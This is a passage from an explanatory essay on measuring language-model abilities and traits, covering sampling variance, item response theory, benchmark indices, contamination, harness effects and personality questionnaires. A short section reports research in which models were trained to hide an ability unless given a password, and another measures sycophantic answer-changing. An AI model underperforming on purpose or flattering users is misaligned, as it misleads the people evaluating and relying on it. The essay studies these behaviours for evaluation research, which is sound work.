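Temperature zero can also exaggerate the effect of wording. If a new wording lowers the probability of the right answer from 51% to 49%, the answer changes from always right to always wrong. Hua and colleagues and Omar and colleagues both used temperature zero, as did Romanou and colleagues for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the changed answers they found may therefore reflect very small changes in probability. Sampling each wording many times at a normal temperature would show how large the changes were. Yuan and colleagues recommend this approach,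 with averages and error bars, when evaluators have the resources.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Repeated sampling can also show what kind of mistakes a model makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into a systematic part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

The table shows the division for three imaginary models that repeatedly total an invoice for $600.

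| Model | Answers | Average squared error | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always $590 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | $590 or $610, equally often | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| C | $580 or $600, equally often | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Models A and B have the same average squared error, but averaging many answers corrects only model B's error. Model A might lack the ability or might tend to leave something out, and an evaluator cannot tell which by repeating the sampling.

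Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family. The tests covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. For questions with a correct answer, the researchers calculated the share of the total error that came from inconsistency between samples. This share was larger on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

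Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which could explain the result, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter responses to the same question. The longer ones were more inconsistent, although their accuracy was similar. This does not prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, since a run that goes wrong may take longer to reach an answer. When they gave the models a larger budget for reasoning, the inconsistent share fell slightly.

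Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues suggest that failures of future AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but this extrapolates a long way from 2025 models and tests with known answers.

The inconsistent share of a model's error can also rise when the model has become less erratic. If bias² falls from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, the inconsistent share rises from 20% to 50%.

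On the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt from sample to sample, so the variance they measured includes the effect of context as well as chance. A model that always chose a certain wrong option after one set of examples, and always the right one after another, would count as inconsistent even though a simple rule predicted its answers. Likewise, misbehaviour that seems random in pooled results may be entirely regular in one kind of context, which an evaluator can discover only by sampling each kind of context separately.

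## Test scores across many tasks as evidence of general abilities

Repeated sampling can show how often a model answers one question correctly. A claim that the model is good at mathematics or reasoning is much broader, because it also covers questions that nobody has asked yet. The usual evidence for such a claim is a pattern of scores on many different questions. Psychologists have studied such patterns in people for more than a century, and AI researchers have borrowed several of their methods.

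### From a pattern of answers to an ability

In these methods an ability is a latent variable, which means that researchers do not observe it directly but infer it from right and wrong answers. A percentage score is a poor substitute because it depends on how hard the questions were. A model that gets 60% on a school test may be weaker than one that gets 40% on a university exam. Item response theory, which test designers developed for people, deals with this by giving each question, or item, its own difficulty. In the two-parameter version, the probability of success is

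$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. If $\theta$ is 1 and $a$ is 1, a model solves an item of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and an item of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. If $a$ is 2, the figures are about 88% and 12%.

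Researchers infer a model's ability from its answers. Suppose a model answers three items of difficulty 0, 1 and 2, each with a discrimination of 1, and gets only the hardest one wrong. The table gives the probability of that result for several possible abilities.

| Ability | Probability of right, right, wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.88 = 12% |
| 1 | 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73 = 27% |
| 2 | 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.50 = 32% |
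| 3 | 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.27 = 23% |

The result is most probable if the ability is about 1.8, but three answers are consistent with a wide range of abilities, so a useful estimate requires many more. Researchers usually don't know the questions' difficulties beforehand, so they estimate difficulties and abilities together from the answers of many models.

The formula could turn out not to fit a model. If one number describes a model's ability, the model should do better on easy items than on hard ones. No value of $\theta$ would fit a model that kept solving items of difficulty 2 while failing items of difficulty 0. Such a model might have several separate abilities, or it might have memorised the answers to the hard items.

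The prediction depends only on $\theta - b$, the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 1 has meaning only relative to specified items or models.

### One scale for many models

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between test scores. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on another, a single underlying factor can summarise both scores. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied this method to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, accounted for much of the variation. Those models are long out of date, but the finding suggested that dozens of tests give largely overlapping information about a model.

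The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's benchmark scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, go out of date quickly, and few models have been tested on all of them. The method therefore gives each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It uses the same curve as item response theory but applies it to whole benchmark scores. Models tested on two benchmarks link them, so a researcher can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

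The estimated capabilities rose steadily with time, although the method used no information about release dates or computing power. This is some evidence that the scale tracks something real, since arbitrary numbers would be unlikely to rise with release date. Epoch AI gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150, and in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) it gave the model of that name 167. The scale's zero point and unit are conventions, so the 17-point gap doesn't mean that the newer model is 11% more able.

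Like an average score, the index is least informative about a model with uneven abilities, such as one that is excellent at programming and poor at law.

### Whether a factor exists inside any one model

A common factor across many models may not correspond to anything inside any of them. For example, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children of different ages because both increase with age. A factor analysis would find a single factor behind height and vocabulary, but no child has a faculty that produces both.

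Scores on different tasks could rise together across models even if the models have no general ability. Suppose a developer builds three models with entirely separate mechanisms for algebra and French, and gives the larger models more training in both. The models score 30%, 60% and 90% in algebra and the same in French. One factor summarises these scores perfectly, but it reflects how much training each model received. Because the mechanisms are separate, damaging a model's algebra would not affect its French.

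This may not matter for forecasting. Whatever the mechanisms are, we can use how a fourth model from this developer does in algebra to predict how it does in French. The forecast fails only when the developer departs from the usual pattern, for instance by training a model on algebra alone. But developers often train models heavily for particular kinds of work, and a forecast based on a general factor would then be too optimistic about everything else.

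Researchers can look for a shared cause inside a model by changing one skill and checking whether others change too. The fine-tuning experiments with bad advice about cars tested tendencies this way. If training a model on algebra alone also made it better at logic puzzles and programming, a mechanism common to all three would become a much better explanation than a common training budget.

### Rating what each question demands

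Another reply to the objection is to estimate abilities from one model's results alone. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did this by rating the demands of each question. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, each scored from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven concern cognitive skills, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five concern fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how long it takes to complete. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people.

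A model's ability on a given scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the hardest of those questions 500 times would lower that percentage to below 40%. The ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would stay the same.

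Adding new models to the study would not change this estimate either. Factors are more likely to change with the set of models. Zhou and colleagues note that factor analyses done only months apart, on different sets of models, found different factors. Their own scales, however, depend on the people who wrote the rubrics and on the language model that applied them.

The researchers then tested whether the ratings predict success on individual questions. For each of 15 models, they trained a statistical predictor on each question's 18 ratings and a rating of how hard its answer was to guess. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Predicting from a model's average accuracy alone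 also scores 0.5, because it assigns the same chance to every question.

The predictors averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks absent from their training and 0.75 on entire benchmarks absent from it. Their predicted probabilities differed from the observed success rates by about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points respectively. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the text of the question. It did as well as the predictors on familiar tasks, slightly worse on new tasks, at 0.79, and much worse on new benchmarks.

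This is good evidence that abilities are more than summaries of past scores, since a general description of a question helped predict results on benchmarks the predictor was not trained on. Still, some of the predictor's success may come from facts that hold for every model, such as some questions being harder and multiple-choice questions being easier to guess. A predictor could separate many successes from failures without any information specific to the model.

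The ability profiles are better evidence of differences between models. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to write out their reasoning did better at logic, calculation and picking out relevant information. They also did better at working out what other people believe, but only about 300 questions tested this. The profiles do not show that there are 18 separate abilities, because Zhou and colleagues got comparable predictions from six of the scales.

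Each predictor learned from thousands of a model's answers, so its accuracy doesn't show that the 18 numbers in a profile would predict as well. Predictions for new benchmarks also got worse mainly for the reasoning models, which were the strongest in the study and are closest to the models people use now. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the drop to a shortage of very difficult questions and to combinations of demands that the benchmarks don't cover. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, but the figures here come from the 2025 version.

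### Contamination and shared training data

Scores on different benchmarks can also rise together because models have memorised the questions. Many benchmarks are on the web, where developers get much of their training text, so the questions can end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. If larger models memorise more of these questions, they will do better on unrelated tests without being better at reasoning or anything else the tests are meant to measure.

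Zhou and colleagues' scale for unusual questions helps a little because it lets a predictor account for how familiar a question is. But the scale relies on GPT-4o's judgment of how likely a question was to have appeared elsewhere. Searching the training data is more reliable. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, searched the published training data of the open model family OLMo 2 and found none of their test scenarios. Most developers don't publish their data, so evaluators usually have to write new questions. A new question can still resemble old ones, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the largest model they tested had learned the general form of their test.

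Shared training data can make models' scores similar even when no test question has leaked. Most developers train on much of the same web text, so their models may have the same strengths. This is less damaging than memorisation because the abilities can still be real, just as pupils who learned algebra from the same textbook can still do algebra. But 15 models from three families provide less evidence than 15 unrelated ones would, and a correlation among them may not hold for a model that learned from different material.

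### Abilities that a test misses

Contamination makes a model look more able than it is, but a test can also make it look less able, for example by requiring it to report something that it already represents. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, investigated this with six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. To find out whether a model has learned which verb agrees with a subject, a researcher can compare the probabilities the model gives to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

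Comparing probabilities directly generally produced equal or better results than asking the model a question. The two measures agreed less when the question was less like simply continuing the sentence. Hu and Levy conclude that failing to answer a question about grammar is not conclusive evidence that a model hasn't learned the grammar. Newer models follow instructions much better, so the gap is probably smaller for them, but commercial developers often don't give researchers the probabilities needed to check.

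In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones using a model's internal activations. They tested the base and chat versions of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. On syntax, the classifier scored 97%, but the models scored only 56.1% when asked to choose the better sentence, which is little better than guessing.

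He and colleagues treat the higher figure as a measure of competence. This is questionable, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and may rely on information that the model itself never uses. To correct for one source of error, they also trained the classifier on random numbers and lowered its score if it did well on those. If it scored 90% on real activations and 60% on random numbers, the corrected score would be 72%. The correction shows that the information comes from the activations, but only an intervention such as steering could show that it affects what the model writes.

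The chat versions of the models did better than the base versions when asked about grammar, but the scores from activations hardly differed between the two. Post-training therefore seems to have made the models' existing information about grammar easier to use, while adding little to it.

Incidental influences also affect probabilities, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues found with a well-known psychological test. In one version, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. Someone who understands that Maxi has a false belief will expect him to look in the blue cupboard. The researchers tested 17 open models on 12 stories of this kind, each with 16 variants, and compared the probabilities of the two locations at the end of a sentence. In half the variants, the character saw the object being moved, so the new location was correct.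 Some sentences described what the character "thinks" and others where the character "goes to get" the object.

The table gives the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models after pre-training.

| Model and wording | Character missed the move | Character saw the move | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, "goes to get" | 54% | 90% | 72% |
| 13B, "thinks" | 94% | 19% | 56% |
| 32B, "goes to get" | 83% | 75% | 79% |
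| 32B, "thinks" | 98% | 35% | 67% |

An evaluator who tested only false beliefs and used the word "thinks" would give the 13B model 94%, which is better than the 83% that people scored. But with that wording, the model also chose the original location in 81% of the stories where the character had seen the move, a difference of only 13 percentage points. With "goes to get", the difference was 44 points. "Goes to get" therefore better showed whether the model kept track of what the character knew, even though it produced a lower score on false beliefs.

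Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the word "thinks" may push a model towards the outdated location because people often use it for beliefs that may be false. They tested this explanation by steering the 7B post-trained model towards "thinks" while it processed stories with "goes to get". Accuracy rose when the character had a false belief and fell when the belief was true, as this explanation predicts.

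They argue that a model deserves credit for understanding beliefs only if it does equally well on true and false ones. That standard seems too strict, since adults also find the true-belief stories somewhat harder. The results fit a partial ability and a strong bias from one word. The ability appears to grow with model size. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models and found larger ones more sensitive to what characters were implied to know.

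### Recovery or new learning

Further training may reveal an ability when prompts and probabilities do not. To test this, in 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability by doing a task badly unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations of good performance without the password. A few demonstrations were often enough to restore the ability.

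In these experiments the researchers knew the ability was there because they had hidden it. For an ordinary model, a higher score after fine-tuning might mean that the training taught it something new. For example, a model might solve 5% of a set of chemistry problems at first, and 70% after training on 50 worked solutions.

The amount of training is a useful clue, because fifty solutions could teach a model how to set out an answer but probably not most of chemistry. Transfer to other topics is also a clue. If the solutions cover only acids and the model improves just as much on electrochemistry, it must have already known the electrochemistry or been able to work it out from what it knew.

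The researcher can strengthen the comparison by training a control model, similar to the first but never taught chemistry, on the same 50 solutions. If the control rises only to 8%, the solutions alone cannot explain the first model's rise to 70%. If the control also reaches 70%, the training was probably enough to teach the skill, and the result is weak evidence of what the first model could do beforehand.

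Researchers can easily make a suitable control in a laboratory, but one is hard to find for a commercial model. Nobody has a copy of GPT-6 Astra that lacks only chemistry, and an earlier or smaller model differs in other ways, including how fast it learns from examples. There are also intermediate cases, where a model may know the reactions and the arithmetic but need 50 solutions to learn to combine them. It seems better to report how much training such a model needed and how far the improvement spread than to assign the case to one category.

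### How much the model explains in agents

A score may also depend on the harness, and some researchers have tried to separate its effect from the model's. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of three models and two harnesses on research tasks in eight scientific domains, with more than 25,000 runs in total. The tasks included identifying the ions in a solution and working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

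Ríos-García and colleagues used the two-parameter formula in an unusual way. They first asked each model separate questions about the facts and the reasoning that each domain required, and used the answers to estimate the model's knowledge and reasoning ability in that domain. They then tested how well these abilities, along with the task and the harness, predicted whether a run would succeed.

Differences between models accounted for 45.2% of the explained variance, more than any other source. The problem's domain and breadth accounted for 32.5%, and individual tasks for 20.7%. The harness and the level of detail in the tool descriptions together accounted for less than 2%. The abstract's figure of 41.4% for the model covers only reasoning ability.

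The shares of "explained" variance divide up the variation in the predicted log-odds of success, the quantity $a(\theta-b)$ in the formula above. They leave out the chance variation between runs with the same predicted probability of success. Suppose that half the runs in an experiment come from a model that succeeds 73% of the time and half from one that succeeds 27% of the time, and nothing else affects the odds of success. The model then accounts for 100% of the explained variance, but someone who knew which model was running and guessed the likelier outcome would still be wrong 27% of the time. The variance of a single result, counted as 1 or 0, is 0.25, and the difference between the models contributes only 0.053 of that, or 21%.

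The 45% doesn't measure one general ability either, because each model had a separate ability estimate for every domain, and the effect of ability on success could also differ between domains. A model that was excellent at circuits and poor at spectroscopy would add to the share, just as a model that was good at everything would. Ríos-García and colleagues tried eight versions of the statistical model, and the figure ranged from 31% to 46% across them. In some versions, tasks had the larger share.

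As with the shares for prompts, the result depends on which systems were compared. The three models were far apart in some domains, while the two harnesses differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions. The result is good evidence that this difference between harnesses hardly matters, but weak evidence about harnesses that handle memory differently, because the study didn't compare any.

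*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) is less favourable to claims about models alone. In its analysis of agent leaderboards, task difficulty accounted for about 33% of the variance and differences between benchmarks for about 26%, and another 24% was unexplained. It concludes that model rankings are less reliable than they look when researchers treat all the differences between combinations of model and harness as real differences between models.

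A small average effect can mislead someone who plans to use a particular model, because the effect on that model may be large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed 60,112 results from safety tests and found that the harness explained only 0.5% of the variance. Yet changing the harness moved a DeepSeek model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 47.5 percentage points.

### One model and two scores on ARC-AGI-3

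A similar difference appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context.

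Item response theory can't show which score reflects the model's ability, because it predicts the same scores whether the adapter made the system more able, which raises $\theta$, or made the tasks easier for the same model, which lowers $b$. If the scores were success rates on equally difficult tasks with a discrimination of 1, the gap would be about 6.4 units of $\theta - b$ in either case.

Which score to use depends on whether the ability is attributed to the whole agent or to the weights. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as the language model plus its harness, so under their definition the two scores belong to different agents. If the claim is about the weights, the analysis of ability in terms of the best conditions supports using the higher score, provided that the adapter doesn't do part of the task. An adapter that manages context selects what the model keeps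 from a long series of moves and observations. This may be no more help than a notebook, which few people would count as cheating, but keeping track of what one has learned about an unfamiliar environment may be part of the skill the test is meant to measure.

Researchers could test other models with the same features. If much weaker models also came close to 100%, the adapter would probably account for most of Astra's improvement. If they improved only slightly, it would be more likely that Astra had the necessary skill and that the Standard harness had hidden some of it. Researchers could also switch off the features one at a time to see whether the improvement came from storing more text or from choosing what to store.

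Until someone does this, naming the harness along with the score is safest. The 99.9% is more relevant to a company that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's context features, at least for tasks like these. Anyone comparing developers needs the 62.7%, because the foundation uses the Standard harness for like-for-like comparisons. OpenAI's statement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" is accurate for the model with the adapter, but with the Standard harness Astra fell more than a third short of the maximum score.

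## Questionnaires and whether they predict what models do

Psychologists measure personality much as they measure ability, by inferring a latent variable from answers to many items. A personality inventory is a list of statements, such as "I am the life of the party", and people rate how well each one describes them, usually from 1 to 5. The most widely used inventories cover the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative feelings).

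Questionnaires would let evaluators measure a language model's propensities in minutes if its answers predicted its behaviour. But a model's answers about itself are just text it produces in one context, and researchers have to test whether they predict what it does in other contexts.

### Consistent answers on personality inventories

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two Big Five inventories, one with 300 items and one with 44. To get varied answers from each model, they put a short self-description before every statement and told the model to answer as that person. One described someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. They combined 50 descriptions with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the rating scale, for 1,250 sets of answers per model.

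They then applied the checks that psychologists use for people. Reliability here means that answers to items about the same trait rise and fall together. Convergent validity means that two tests of the same trait agree. For GPT-4o, scores on the two inventories had an average correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.00 for the base version of Llama 2 70B and about 0.8 for the version trained to chat. Among models that had been through post-training, larger ones generally did better.

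Serapio-García and colleagues also tested criterion validity, which is whether scores relate to other measures as theory predicts. Agreeable people tend to be less aggressive, and in the larger post-trained models, sets of answers that scored high on agreeableness also scored low on a test of aggression. These other tests were questionnaires too, so the results show that a model's self-descriptions are consistent with each other, but not that a model with a high agreeableness score acts agreeably.

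The correlations also come from one model answering as 50 different people. They show that when a description raises extraversion on one inventory, it also raises it on the other, as expected if the model portrays each person consistently. Portraying many people well is an ability, and a model can have it without having any particular personality by default. The published version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, describes models as mimicking human traits and claims reliability and validity only for some models under specific prompting configurations.

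A model could also learn from its training data which answers go together. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, notes that items from a common Big Five inventory appear word for word in text collected from the web.

In another experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues told models which trait to show and how strongly, using adjectives such as "talkative" and qualifiers such as "extremely". In 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level and the resulting score had an average correlation of at least 0.80. The instructions also affected the social media posts that the models wrote. But the style of a post is closely related to self-description, and a harder test would be whether a model that describes itself as cautious also makes cautious decisions.

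### Comparing self-reports with decisions

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, ran such a test on 12 post-trained models. The models completed a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game, the model was told that some of the 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model a moral dilemma, then showed it a user's conflicting opinion and recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Each model did every task 27 times, with different system prompts, temperatures and random seeds.

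Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from studies of people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

These models answered questionnaires fairly consistently. When Han and colleagues compared six base models with their post-trained versions, scores on the Big Five personality traits varied 40% less after post-training. Despite this consistency, the models' self-descriptions did not predict their decisions well.

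However, a lack of correlation between self-ratings and behaviour across runs of one model is weak evidence that its self-description is wrong. If a model always rated its own caution at 4 out of 5 and always played the card game cautiously, neither measure would vary, so they could not correlate even though the description was accurate. Correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour are also weak in people, rarely above 0.20. With 27 runs of one model, a true correlation of 0.20 would be statistically significant only about one time in six.

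The experiment with personas avoids the first problem because it deliberately changes the self-description. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, then tested whether they could detect that instruction from the models' answers and behaviour. The agreeableness score clearly predicted the instruction, with a coefficient of 3.95 in the statistical model for one wording of the prompt. Sycophancy hardly predicted it, with a coefficient of 0.03. Telling models to have strong self-regulation likewise changed their questionnaire answers but did not reliably change how they played the card game. At least for these two behaviours, a prompt can change what a model reports about itself without much changing its decisions.

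### Separating a trait from a response bias

Questionnaire scores may not measure the traits they are named after. People sometimes agree with statements regardless of content, which psychologists call acquiescence. Test designers deal with this by including reverse-worded items. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is a forward item, because agreeing indicates more neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is a reverse item. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Someone who agrees with both may prefer the high end of the response scale.

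Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this idea to separate traits from response bias in 56 post-trained models. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the scale, and let $F$ and $R$ be a model's average raw answers to the forward and reverse items. A trait pushes $F$ and $R$ in opposite directions, while a response bias pushes both the same way:

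$$F = \text{trait} + \text{bias}, \qquad R = (2m - \text{trait}) + \text{bias}$$

Solving these equations gives

$$\text{trait} = m + \frac{F-R}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F+R}{2} - m$$

The table shows two invented models on a scale from 1 to 5, where $m$ is 3. The last two columns give the score each model would get from a questionnaire with only one kind of item, after the usual flipping of answers to reverse items (1 becomes 5, and so on).

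| Model | F | R | Trait | Bias | Score from forward items only | Score from reverse items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 2.4 |

A questionnaire with only forward items would give both models a neuroticism score of 4. With only reverse items, model B would score 2.4 and look calmer than average. An evaluator could therefore make model B look anxious or calm by choosing which kind of item to use.

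Meyer and colleagues gave the models the 300-item inventory that Serapio-García and colleagues had used, but without any self-descriptions, and presented each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero. They compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. $F$ and $R$ should be negatively correlated if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. The correlations for the other four traits were also negative among people and positive among models.

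If trait and bias are independent, the correlation $\rho$ between $F$ and $R$ also gives the share of the variance between respondents that comes from bias:

$$\text{share from bias} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. For neuroticism, it was 9% for people and 84% for models. Five models each gave the same number to every item. Excluding these models lowered the five correlations, but all of them stayed positive.

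The results differ from those of the earlier study of the same inventory because Serapio-García and colleagues compared the different people that one model was told to portray, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared different models answering by default. A model may describe an assigned character coherently but, without one, give answers that depend mostly on the rating scale.

Bias fell only slightly with size among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the decline was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. More capable models therefore seem less biased, although ten models are too few for a precise comparison.

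Bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. The usual measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of items $k$ and their average correlation $\bar r$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 give an alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would consider excellent. But if agreeing always raises the score, a tendency to choose high numbers can produce such correlations as easily as a trait can.

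To test this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, for which they had data from 1,507 people. Some were questionnaires and others were tasks such as choosing between lotteries, where a model might favour the option labelled B whether or not it is riskier. Across all 29 instruments, the models' answers became less consistent as the share of reverse items rose, with a correlation of −0.95. The average correlation between items fell from 0.61 on instruments with almost no reverse items to about zero on balanced ones. The correlation between consistency and the share of reverse items was much weaker in people, at −0.41, and their answers stayed consistent on balanced instruments.

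Many published reliability figures for models are therefore weak evidence of a trait, especially if the questionnaire had few reverse-scored items. Behavioural tasks have the same weakness when the risky option always has the same label.

The formula can also count a reasonable answer as bias. A model might disagree with both "I like to go to parties" and "I prefer to stay at home" because an AI system does neither. Both answers respond to the content of the statements, but averaging them gives a negative bias and a trait score near the midpoint. In one of the lottery tasks, the labels also varied with whether the gambles involved gains or losses, so a model that treats losses differently from gains would look biased. These cases probably don't explain the whole result, since many models leaned towards the high end of the scale and the relationship between reliability and reverse items held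 across ten ways of asking the questions.

### Traits that models share

The 81–90% figure is a share of the differences between models, so it can't show whether any single model has a stable trait. Suppose ten models all have an agreeableness of exactly 4 and differ only in their bias towards high numbers. That bias would account for all of the variation between them, even though each model was reliably agreeable. Developers train their models on similar data and towards similar ideals of a helpful assistant, so shared traits are quite plausible.

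A shared trait would appear in the models' average rather than in their differences. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, most trait estimates were close to the midpoint, which counts against a strong shared trait in that group. For any one model, though, a midpoint estimate is ambiguous. A model that answers 4 to every item has $F = R = 4$, which gives a trait of 3 and a bias of 1. Here the 3 means only that the content of the items made no difference, although it looks like a moderate personality. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions.

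Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine commercially available models seven questionnaires on personality, moral views and attitudes to other people. The models tended to score above the midpoint on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and concern for fairness, and below it on social dominance and sadistic impulses. A preference for high numbers alone would not easily produce both the high and the low scores.

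The two studies are compatible. Most of the 56 models in the first study were open, many of them small, and the proprietary models showed weaker bias. The strongest models may share a socially approved way of describing themselves, while weaker models often respond to the rating scale instead. A shared self-description would do little to help an evaluator choose between two strong models, even if it were accurate for both.

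### Repeatable answers and the named trait

Shao and colleagues also found differences between the nine models that persisted from run to run. They gave each model every questionnaire five times in English and five times in Chinese, sending each item as a separate request. Most of the models gave highly repeatable answers. A statistical classifier trained on the ratings from four of the runs could identify which model had produced the remaining run about 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When they trained the classifier in one language and tested it in the other, the best results were 73% and 78%, depending on the direction.

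This is good evidence that something about the models is stable across samples and partly stable across languages, but it doesn't show that this is agreeableness or any other trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. A model that always answered 4 and another that always answered 2 would be perfectly repeatable and easy to tell apart, yet both would have a trait estimate of 3. Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are fairly stable within a model, particularly within one inventory, so a bias can be a real propensity of the model and still be unrelated to the named trait.

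Models' tendency to leave certain items unanswered is also repeatable and distinctive, but it measures neither extraversion nor emotional stability. Shao and colleagues asked up to five times for a valid rating and recorded an item as missing if they never got one. This happened for 13% of items overall, but for 38% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and only 2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The pattern of missing answers was enough to identify the model 67–78% of the time. Missing answers were common for extraversion and emotional stability, where items often assume a social life or feelings, and rare for items about dominance or causing harm.

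Lin describes a stricter standard, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004. A test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in whatever is being tested and changes in it cause changes in the score. Repeating a test cannot establish either condition. Researchers would have to change the attribute, confirm the change independently of the questionnaire, and check whether the score changed too. The persona experiments by Han and colleagues show one way this can go wrong, because the agreeableness score rose sharply without a matching change in sycophancy.

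Lin argues that researchers should develop counterparts of human traits that suit language models. Worrying about the future, for instance, presupposes a continuing self that can be harmed, and nobody has established that language models have one. Removing the unsuitable items from a human questionnaire might not be enough, since the remaining items may still not describe how models differ from one another.

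One alternative to self-description is to have models judge words. Meyer and colleagues describe *Machine individuality* (2026), in which Valentin Kriegmair and Dirk Wulff did this with more than 100,000 words. They divided each model's judgments into what all models agree on, a general lean towards one end of the scale, and model-specific reactions to particular words. The last part is a better candidate for a model's individual character, because neither a shared view nor a response bias can produce it. Researchers would still need to find out which behaviour it predicts.

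### Questions about a specific behaviour

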